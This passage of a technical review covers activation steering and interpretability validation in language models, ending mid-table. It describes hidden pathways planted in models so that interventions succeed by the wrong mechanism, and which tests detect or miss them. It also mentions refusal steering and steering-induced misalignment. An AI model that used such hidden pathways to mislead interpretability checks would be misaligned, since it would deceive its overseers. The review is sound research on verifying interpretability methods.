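In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) avoid this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stay the same, but some interventions switch them on. If an intervention produces the expected answer and turning the pathways off makes the answer revert, the intervention succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

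They used this to check whether distance from natural activations can pick out the misleading successes, which work through the wrong mechanism. The score is the chance that a measure ranks a misleading success above a genuine one, so guessing would get 0.5. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

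Grant and colleagues had proposed a test that considers more than an activation's distance from natural ones. It fits a flat surface to the nearest natural activations, takes the part of the patched activation that lies off the surface, and adds that part to other natural activations. If the output changes, the departure counts as harmful. The test did well in a small artificial network but was erratic in language models, scoring 0.87 for one kind of planted pathway in GPT-2 small and 0.23 for another in Pythia-1.4B.

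Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They hold each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. In the four-coordinate example, this would hold unit 3 at zero and expose the flip of B1. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that also checks combinations did better in most of these cases, but not all.

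DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the "he" and "she" task in models with pathways that the neuron test can detect, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. They had made the pathways strong, so this shows what a search will do if such pathways exist. It doesn't show how often they exist.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successful interventions on subject-verb agreement at the last token depended on out-of-range activity. Few researchers would restrict a search this way, so such hidden pathways may be rare in ordinary use. Pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range could be more common, and the test would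 miss many of them.

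## Strong steering and what a model normally computes

Researchers who steer a model often push an activation much further than any input would. Many do this only to control the model's behaviour, but some also treat the result as evidence about how the model normally works, which is a much stronger claim.

### Adding a vector and fixing a feature

The usual method adds a vector v to the residual stream h:

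h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that show some concept minus the average on prompts that don't. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse this choice in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*.

Researchers can also fix a feature at a chosen value c, which they call clamping. If the feature currently has the value f and its direction is d, then

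h′ = h + (c − f)d

Suppose a feature is usually about 4 when it is active, and a researcher fixes it at 20, five times its usual value, at every token. This adds 20 at a token where the feature was off and 16 where it was already at 4. Adding a vector would instead make the same change at every token.

Normalisation makes the length of the steering vector important. Suppose the vector is at right angles to the residual stream. Normalisation shrinks the original content to 89% of its usual size if the vector is half as long as the stream, and to 10% if it is ten times as long. With an even longer vector, the next layer receives almost the same input whatever the prompt was.

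According to the online article *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the best steering strength was about half the size of a layer's typical activation, and the useful range around it was so narrow that it was hard to find one strength that worked for every prompt. Fixing feature values also worked better than adding vectors, which contradicts earlier results for Gemma models.

### The multipliers in Anthropic's circuit tracing

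Some of the best-known uses of strong steering as evidence come from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLPs from a large set of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all the layers after it. The researchers used these features to draw a graph of how a model reaches an answer, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

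The researchers used one graph to explain how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". To suppress a group of features, they multiplied the features' activations by −1. These features are never negative in normal use, so even a factor of −1 gives them values they never normally take. Setting a feature to zero subtracts its contribution once, multiplying it by −1 subtracts it twice, and multiplying it by −5 subtracts it six times. Suppressing the features for "say something with A in second place" had little effect at −1, and the researchers had to use −5 to see a clear effect.

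Ameisen and colleagues write that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they had to use negative multiples. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often used values well above its typical ones. They suspect they had to "overcompensate" because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, since several features often have the same function. But a feature that matters less than the graph suggests would also need a large multiplier, so an effect that appears only at a multiplier of −5 is weak evidence for the graph.

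The results were more specific than general damage would explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, reversing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same logic predicts 92. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

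### Constrained patching

A feature that writes to several layers is easy to count twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP output in layer 2 and 1 in layer 3, and the layer 3 MLP adds its 1 in response to layer 2's output. If a researcher adds 1 at both layers while the model runs, the layer 3 MLP also adds its own 1 in response to the change in layer 2, so the total is 3 instead of 2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

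1. Run the model normally, and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and multiply the feature's activation by some factor.
3. Calculate how this changes each MLP output in the range, using the saved activations.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, and let the MLPs in later layers respond freely. Keep the attention patterns as they were.

In the example, layer 3's output stays at its saved value plus 1, so the total change is 2.

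Constrained patching controls where the edit acts, but it doesn't make the edited values natural. It also blocks any response within the chosen range, so the result depends on where the range ends. For each group of features in the acronym example, the researchers chose the end point that suppressed the answer most. That choice is reasonable for checking the direction of an effect, but it makes the effect's size hard to interpret.

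Some of the predictions are also nearly certain to succeed. If the graph shows feature A feeding directly into feature B, then suppressing A has to suppress B, because the researchers calculated that link from the model's weights and kept the attention patterns fixed. The experiment is a real test only of whether the effect continues from B to later features and to the answer.

The researchers also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, without using negative multiples. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is better evidence about normal computation than the result at −5, though the nearly guaranteed direct links may account for part of the correlation.

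### Three claims about a steering result

A steering experiment may support any of three claims, which need different tests:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the model's behaviour | Compare the output with and without the edit |
| The effect is specific to the chosen direction | Make edits of the same size in other directions |
| The model normally uses the state that the edit creates | Insert the natural activation, steer by a natural amount, and check that later layers treat the edited value as they would treat a natural one |

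A change in behaviour under strong steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the steered direction, though people often infer this. Showing that only one direction changes the behaviour isn't enough either, because that direction may act through a hidden pathway.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested all three claims. They began with a task whose rules are fully known, so they could predict exactly what the model should do next if it used the edited state.

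### An edit that the model carries forward

The task is to keep track of a state through a series of moves. In one version, the states are the quaternions 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. A move multiplies the state by i or j, or undoes such a multiplication. Starting from 1, the move i followed by j gives −k, while j followed by i gives +k. The order of the moves affects only the sign, so the model has to follow the sequence to get the sign right. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, which also give eight states but follow a different rule for the sign.

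Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current sign without changing the sign in the text. They averaged the layer 12 activations for each state and added the difference between the two averages, using only 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. The size of the edit therefore came from natural activations.

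Suppose the text gives the state as −k and the edit changes the internal record to +k. If the next move is i, the model should now write a minus sign, because i × k = −j. If the next move is j, it should write a plus sign, because j × k = i. The edit is the same in both cases, so for it to succeed, later layers have to combine the edited state with the move. An edit that always pushed the model towards one sign would fail in one of the two cases.

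The table shows how often the next sign followed from the edited state:

| Model and setting | Quaternions | Symmetries of a square |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, given a correct record of earlier states | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, same-rank edits in random directions | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Qwen, writing its own record | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, given a correct record | 0.93 | 0.94 |

When Qwen wrote its own record, the researchers kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit (46% for quaternions and 77% for the square). The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of the kept quaternion runs and 85% of the kept square runs.

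All the moves appear in the prompt, so an activation for the current state might already contain the next answer. To check this, the researchers took activations from other prompts where the same state was followed by a different sign, and inserted them into the current run. The model followed the current move 80% of the time for quaternions and 90% of the time for the square. In the remaining cases, it copied the continuation from the other prompt.

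This is strong evidence that the model reads the edited value and updates it by the rules of the task. Shih and colleagues call such a value a register. This doesn't show that ordinary models keep similar registers, because this one depended on the training. The researchers trained another copy on the same moves with only the final answers. A probe could still read the current sign perfectly in that copy, since the sign was the token in the text, but editing the sign left the next one at chance.

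Steering can produce answers similar to those from the register edit without making the same edit. A steering vector for the quaternion task, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples when added at eight times its original size. The change was about twice as large as the register edit, and only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the register's 16 dimensions. The vector doesn't write to the register directly, though later layers might still convert it into the register's format.

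### Function vectors at many times the natural size

That vector is a function vector, a steering vector meant to make a model perform a task that it would otherwise learn from examples in the prompt. Shih and colleagues next tested function vectors on two ordinary language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish.

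Each correct prompt had ten examples followed by a new word. A shuffled version paired the same words wrongly, for example "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The researchers added the function vector at the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much more the model favoured the right answer over another answer from the same task.

For a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and again at every layer after it. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The last replacement overwrites the vector from which the model computes its logits, so the reference comes close to copying the correct prompt's answer. They then calculated

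relative effect = average gain from an edit / average gain from the reference

| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22).

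These results rule out the idea that steering works by recreating the natural activation at that layer. If it did, inserting the real activation should have worked at least as well as steering, but it had almost no effect.

The failure at natural size shows that a natural amount of this vector does very little, but not that a new mechanism switches on at high strength. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking Qwen's vector 77-fold would reduce it from 54% to 0.7%, which is exactly what the researchers measured. In Llama, the same calculation predicts 3.2%, and the researchers measured 1.7%.

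### Other directions of the same size

A vector 77 times longer than the natural change might have an effect whatever its direction. Shih and colleagues checked this by scaling other vectors to the same length as each function vector:

| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 61% | 9% |
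| Function vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for an unrelated task did about as well as the task's own, and even a random direction had some effect. A researcher who tested only the task's own vector in Qwen would see it work and might wrongly conclude that its direction represents the past tense.

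One possible explanation for Qwen's result is that the shuffled examples make wrong answers more likely. Any strong steering that reduced the examples' influence would then raise the score. The experiment doesn't test this.

The difference between Qwen and Llama may not be general. The experiments used different tasks, layers and steering strengths for the two models, and the researchers chose each setting because steering worked well there. Testing both models on both tasks would give a better comparison.

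Llama's result supports the claim that the effect is specific to a direction. It doesn't support the claim that the model normally uses the steered state, because even in Llama the natural activation and the natural-sized vector had almost no effect.

### What a test at one layer can miss

The researchers added Qwen's function vector after its seventh block and Llama's after its eighth, but they built both vectors from the averaged outputs of heads in later blocks. A model processing the correct prompt has therefore not yet computed those heads' outputs at the tested site, so it is unsurprising that moving its activation from that site to a shuffled prompt achieves little.

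The early site probably also inflates the figures of 77 and 26. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and end the same way, so their activations at the last token may differ very little until later layers compare the examples. The natural change is also much smaller than the residual stream activation, so a vector 77 times as long as the change isn't necessarily 77 times as long as the activation.

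Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task information could be at another token or layer, spread over several activations, or computed later. Replacing only the last token's activation leaves the rest of the shuffled prompt in place, and later heads can still read the wrong pairs from it. The researchers compared the steered activation with the natural one only at the layer they edited. Comparing the two again after the heads that normally carry the task would show whether the steered activation becomes more natural in later layers.

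They tested whether the model soon turns the function vector into a lasting representation of the task. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed. For all 14 vectors tested, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect remained only when they subtracted at blocks 22–24 or later in Qwen and 18–25 or later in Llama. The added vector therefore has to stay in the residual stream for many layers, so the model probably doesn't convert it early into an ordinary task state.

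Another test assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The steering effect didn't switch with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the same label. The vectors therefore don't carry a general signal for "give the correct answer".

### States that no prompt can produce

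Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that if a model's initial weights are random, with probability 1 no prompt can put the model in a steered state.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. Nearly all of the activation space consists of gaps between these points. The proof shows that steering lands in a gap:

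1. Take two prompts, and let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other. The two activations match only if g = 0.
2. If the model's neurons use a smooth function such as GELU, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
3. Such a function behaves like a polynomial in one important way. Unless it is zero everywhere, the weights that make it zero have a total volume of zero.
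4. Mishra and colleagues construct a set of weights for which g isn't zero. Random weights therefore have probability zero of producing a match.
5. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

An earlier result about transformers extends the argument to trained models. Mishra and colleagues' proof covers random steering vectors and vectors made by subtracting one average from another. Someone could choose a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token.

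The proof concerns exact equality, so it also applies to tiny edits. In the first toy model, whose final output is (a − 10)², changing a from 9 to 9.000001 gives a value that no input produces, but the output only changes from 1 to 0.999998. The theorem doesn't distinguish this edit from one a million times larger, so it can't be used to show that strong steering is less natural than mild steering.

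Exact equality is also a stricter standard than anyone would use to compare ordinary prompts. The proof depends on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so even adding a comma to a question almost surely changes them. The important question for interpretability is whether some prompt comes close to producing the steered activations, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them, although experiments on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

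They sometimes go further and write that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. This doesn't follow, because different activations can produce the same text. In their own experiments, some prompts produced behaviour similar to steering, though the activations from those prompts remained far from the steered ones.

### Trying to turn steered states back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues also ran an inversion test, using an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position.

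The experiments covered small instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to about a billion parameters. They used two kinds of steering vector, one for refusal and one for a personality trait, with ten prompts each. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one.

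They then forced the algorithm to continue by choosing the nearest token at each step. In most cases it rebuilt the original prompt exactly, even at high steering strengths. When they ran the rebuilt prompts without steering, the models behaved normally. So steering doesn't seem to move the activations towards those of another prompt that asks for the new behaviour.

The failure at the first token was nearly inevitable, however, because the model has seen only one token at that point, so there are only as many natural activations as tokens in the vocabulary. A prompt with extra text in front could produce many more states, but the algorithm assumes the new prompt has the same length as the old one. The researchers tried putting examples in front of the question, and the activations moved further from the steered ones. They accept that this doesn't rule out every possible prompt.

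### How outputs change as strength increases

The proof can't compare mild and strong steering, so any reason to treat them differently has to come from what happens as the strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts and scored each response for coherence. All 313 responses passed the coherence threshold at a strength of 1, but 63 passed at a strength of 3 and 4 passed at a strength of 5. The researchers steered across the first 16 layers, so the effects may have accumulated from layer to layer, much like the double counting that constrained patching avoids.

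Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this kind of decline with two measures. For each question, they take a pair of answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives one of the two.

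Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 3% and 1% to 0.09% and 0.01%. The favourable review is now nine times as likely as the other, up from three, so the preference for it has increased. But their combined probability has fallen from 4% to 0.1%, so the model nearly always writes something else. A researcher who measured only the ratio of the two probabilities would think stronger steering had worked better.

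Xu and colleagues assume that natural activations lie on or near a limited region of the activation space, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. They call this reliability validity, and model it as

validity = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α is the steering strength, α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the natural region, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. Preference and utility then follow

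preference = (sα + t) × validity + b

utility = u × validity + w

where s, t, b, u and w are constants. Steering increases preference directly through sα, while falling validity reduces its effect. Utility has no such direct term, so it only declines. With α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, s = 1, and t and b both zero, the results are:

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
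| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 makes the preference weaker, as well as making the model less reliable.

The formulas matched the measured curves closely in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far the activations were from the natural region. They assumed that validity falls as steering gets stronger, and fitted the constants for that decline to the same curves it was meant to explain. With separate constants for positive and negative steering, the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters. The close fit shows that the curves have this shape, but it doesn't show that distance from natural activations causes it. The curves also looked similar when the researchers fine-tuned the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

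Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that some of the decline can happen even when there are no later layers to process the activation incorrectly. They study a simplified model in which the logits are computed directly from the steered vector. Each token has a number M, which measures how much more likely the token is in texts about the target concept than in the contrast texts. Steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one.

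For example, take three tokens with M equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| Strength | M = 2 | M = 1 | M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

The middle token becomes more likely at first, then less likely as the token with the highest M takes over. In a full vocabulary, most tokens related to the concept would also rise and fall, and the model would end up repeating a few extreme ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same pattern. They suggest that there is a useful range of strengths in which words related to the concept are more likely but the output is still varied. The best strength also depends on the prompt.

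Poor text under strong steering therefore does not by itself show that the activations have left their natural range. Both explanations could be right, since later layers in real models may process an unusual activation incorrectly. One way to separate them is to steer along a path that stays closer to natural activations, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), and check whether text quality declines less.

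### A behaviour within reach of an edit

If strong steering reliably produces a behaviour, the layers after the steered activation can produce that behaviour with their weights unchanged. This is useful to know even when no prompt leads to that activation, because anyone who can download the model's weights can steer it in the same way. It is much weaker evidence about what people can make the model do through a chat window alone. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report the risks from these two kinds of access separately.

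A smaller edit that also works makes it more plausible that the model normally uses the steered state, but doesn't prove it. In Liu and Chen's models with planted hidden pathways, the misleading edits were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The register edit is more convincing because the researchers could predict a different result for each next move, and the model's answers usually matched the predictions.

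## Ways to keep interventions close to natural activations

Steering by a natural amount often has too little effect to be useful, as Shih and colleagues found with function vectors. Grant and colleagues penalised unnatural activations while searching for directions to patch. Several methods from 2026 learn the distribution of natural activations and use it to guide or correct the edit.

### Pulling a steered activation back

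Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual stream activations, which they collected by running Llama models on web text. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. They learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. During training, the researchers mix a natural activation z with noise ε:

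mixture = (1 − t)z + tε

The number t, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation z to the noise ε. Starting from noise and moving in the opposite direction in small steps then produces something that resembles a natural activation.

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues start partway through this process:

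1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each dimension so that natural activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Mix the result with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5).
4. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in about 20 small steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and put the activation back into the language model.

With more noise, the diffusion model corrects more of the activation but also keeps less of the edit.

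The method only helps if the diffusion model has learned the right distribution. Luo and colleagues checked this with the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. This distance compares the means and covariances of two sets, and lower is better. Two sets of real activations give the lowest score anyone could expect:

| Language model | Two real sets | Diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
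|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The autoencoder's task was easier, because it reconstructed real activations while the diffusion model started from pure noise. Even so, the result for Llama 8B is more than twice the lowest possible score, so calling the generated activations "near-indistinguishable" from real ones seems too strong. They look right in a plot of their two main directions of variation, but so do the autoencoder's reconstructions.

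The Fréchet distance can also miss important differences, because activations with the right means and covariances may still be unnatural, as in the toy model whose component outputs only 9 or 11.

### Fluency at the same steering effect

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 random sparse autoencoder features in Llama 8B. They varied the steering strength, and a language model graded each output for fluency and for how well it expressed the feature. For the same steering effect, the corrected outputs were more fluent than the uncorrected ones. The correction also improved steering towards positive sentiment and three personality traits. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

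In one example on the project page for *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, a model steered towards positive sentiment continues "as a young child, I was" by repeating that it was "a very good student". With correction, it moves on to a story about a little girl. In one comparison of steering towards an "evil" trait, a strength of 2 without correction and 3 with it both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The corrected answers were more clearly evil, but at that score neither set was well written.

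These results support Xu and colleagues' assumption that strong steering harms the text partly by moving activations away from natural ones. Weaker steering did not match the corrected edit's combination of fluency and effect, so the correction did more than weaken the edit.

The correction can still undo individual edits. Suppose a researcher changes a from 9 to 10 in the toy model. A perfect diffusion model would return 9 half the time, which cancels the edit, and 11 the other half, which doubles it. If the researcher set a to 14 instead, the correction would almost always return 11. In each case the result is a natural value, but not the one the researcher meant to test.

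Using a diffusion model to correct a steered activation may change parts of it that the steering vector left alone, so researchers can't attribute the whole effect to the vector. This matters more for explaining a model than for controlling it. Correcting unsteered activations in Llama 8B raised its loss by 0.05, so the procedure has an effect of its own. A fair test would compare steered and corrected activations with unsteered and corrected ones, and measure how much of the original edit remains. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving the diffusion model the unnoised activation as an extra input could reduce the loss of information.

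### Following a curve

Another approach avoids moving activations through unnatural regions. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and examined its activations at layer 28 of 32. The average activations for the seven possible answers form a rough circle in calendar order. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes through the inside of this circle, where there may be no natural activations.

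The researchers keep the 64 directions in which the activations vary most and fit a smooth closed curve, their activation manifold, through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replace the activation with each of 50 points along the curve in turn and record the model's output. For comparison, they do the same along the straight line.

They fit a second curve to the probabilities that the unmodified model gives its answers. A steered output is natural, by their measure, if it lies close to this curve. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

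distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

It is zero if the two are identical. If the steered model gives Monday and Thursday 50% each, and the nearest point on the curve gives Monday 100%, the distance is −log(√0.5), or about 0.35. The researchers add up the distances along the path, so a lower total means more natural outputs:

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
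| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Steering along the curve moves the answer through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word can become more likely than any day. A similar difference appeared in a small video model of a car climbing a hill, where straight-line steering blurred the car and steering along a curve moved it smoothly.

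Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide than the straight line for these tasks. But the method requires that researchers already know the concept's values and their order, and that the answer states the value directly. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and flattery among the concepts they have not yet tried.

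### Seven days or a continuous circle

The weekday curve is interpolated between only seven data points, so the model may never produce an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday, just as the toy component never outputs 10.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation at the weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. Near each day, a step had little effect on later layers, but between days it had a large one. Earlier studies had found that models respond weakly to small changes around natural activations, so Gupta and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of seven separate states.

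If the gaps between days on the circle had a meaning, it might be time of day, with late Monday lying closer to Tuesday. The time in a sentence shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Moving the activation along the circle also hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while an equally large change off the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

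Gupta and colleagues then looked at almost 50,000 passages of web text ending in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. This is more direct evidence than the jumps, because it doesn't depend on treating a weak response as a sign of a natural activation.

Steering at layer 28 did give smoother changes, as in the earlier study. A layer so close to the output probably represents the coming answer more than the day itself, and probabilities can shift smoothly from one answer to another. So the smooth outputs in that study don't show that the model represents weekdays continuously in its earlier layers.

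If natural activations come in clusters, it makes more sense to choose where an edit ends than to smooth the path to it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) does this when steering a model from one language to another, adjusting the steering strength for each input so that the activation lands inside the target language's region, or basin.

### A concept with real values in between

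A number-prediction experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer test of curved paths. The researchers showed Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its activations also followed a smooth curve as the distribution's mean went from 300 to 700. The researchers could fill in the gaps along this curve with real data by writing prompts with means of 350, 400 and so on.

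They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming for 500. Straight-line steering could reach a mean of 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve kept their standard deviation closer to the original 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the predictions for 300 and 700 would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

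A wide spread can also occur naturally. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the unmodified model widened its predictions and took about 300 tokens to narrow them again. Straight-line steering may therefore produce outputs that are odd for a steady list but normal after a sudden change. Sarfati and colleagues don't compare the steered activations with those that follow a sudden change, and their experiments cover only lists of numbers.

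### Learning the path without labels

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, remove the need to label each prompt or put the answers in order. Researchers still have to supply a list of possible answers, such as the seven days. The method works as follows:

1. Run about 1,000 prompts, and save each activation along with the probabilities that the model gives the listed answers.
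2. Train a small network, the encoder, to turn each activation into a short code. The distance between two codes should match the difference between the two sets of probabilities.
3. Find the path between two activations along which the code changes least in total.
4. Insert points from this path into the model.

Oozeer and colleagues compared this with their own runs of the earlier methods, on the same four tasks. They used the same kind of naturalness score, where lower is better:

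| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was the most natural for the two short lists of answers and least natural for the two long ones. The labelled curve was hardly better than a straight line, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found a nearly threefold advantage. The new runs used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, which may partly explain the difference.

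Neither older method changed the model's output much in these runs. On the weekday task, a day of the week was the model's top answer at only 4–5% of the points along their paths. The target day was the top answer at the end of their paths for 29% of pairs, compared with 76% for the learned path. A method can get a good naturalness score by barely changing the output, so the score means little without a measure of whether the steering worked.

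Oozeer and colleagues warn that the methods aren't directly comparable, because the older ones replaced 64 dimensions of the activation while theirs replaced all 4,096. When they restricted their method to 64 dimensions, it no longer steered the model.

The learned path also shows why natural outputs don't prove that the mechanism is natural. The encoder's training and the score both depend on output probabilities. Like optimal ablation, the method chooses activations for the outputs they produce, and nothing in step 3 keeps the points in between close to natural activations, so a path that works through a hidden pathway could score very well.

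### A natural activation in the wrong run

As with resampling, a natural activation may not fit the rest of the run. Replacing 64 dimensions leaves the other 4,032 unchanged, so the two parts may encode different days. Replacing all 4,096 avoids that mismatch but discards whatever else the activation encoded about the prompt. The new activation can also be inconsistent with the activations at other tokens, which later attention heads still read.

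Luo and colleagues' correction has the same limitation, because their diffusion model treats each token separately, without the prompt as input. In the toy model with output a − b, where the two components are always equal, a correction trained only on a would accept a = 11 even when b is 9. In a language model, the correction could leave one token in a state typical of refusing a request and the next in a state typical of agreeing to it. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together, which would catch some of these conflicts, but not conflicts with other layers.

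Keeping interventions close to natural activations is useful for controlling a model, but Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways that it can't replace checking later layers.

### Changes of the same size

Researchers can also leave an intervention as it is and measure how much damage any change of that size would do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, by Kousar and Zia, does this for image classifiers. For each block of a network, the test works like this:

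1. Replace the block's output with its mean over 256 images, and record the change this makes.
2. Shuffle the entries of that change and add the shuffled version to the original output instead. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (0, −4, 3), which has the same length.
3. Compare how much accuracy the model loses in each case, averaging over ten shuffles.

If the real ablation does more damage, the block's content must matter beyond the size of the change. Kousar and Zia call the difference the content effect. They ran the test on 50,000 images with MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of processing sequences called Mamba, and with two models that use only attention:

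| Model | Average damage per block | Largest content effect, either direction | Content effects relative to damage |
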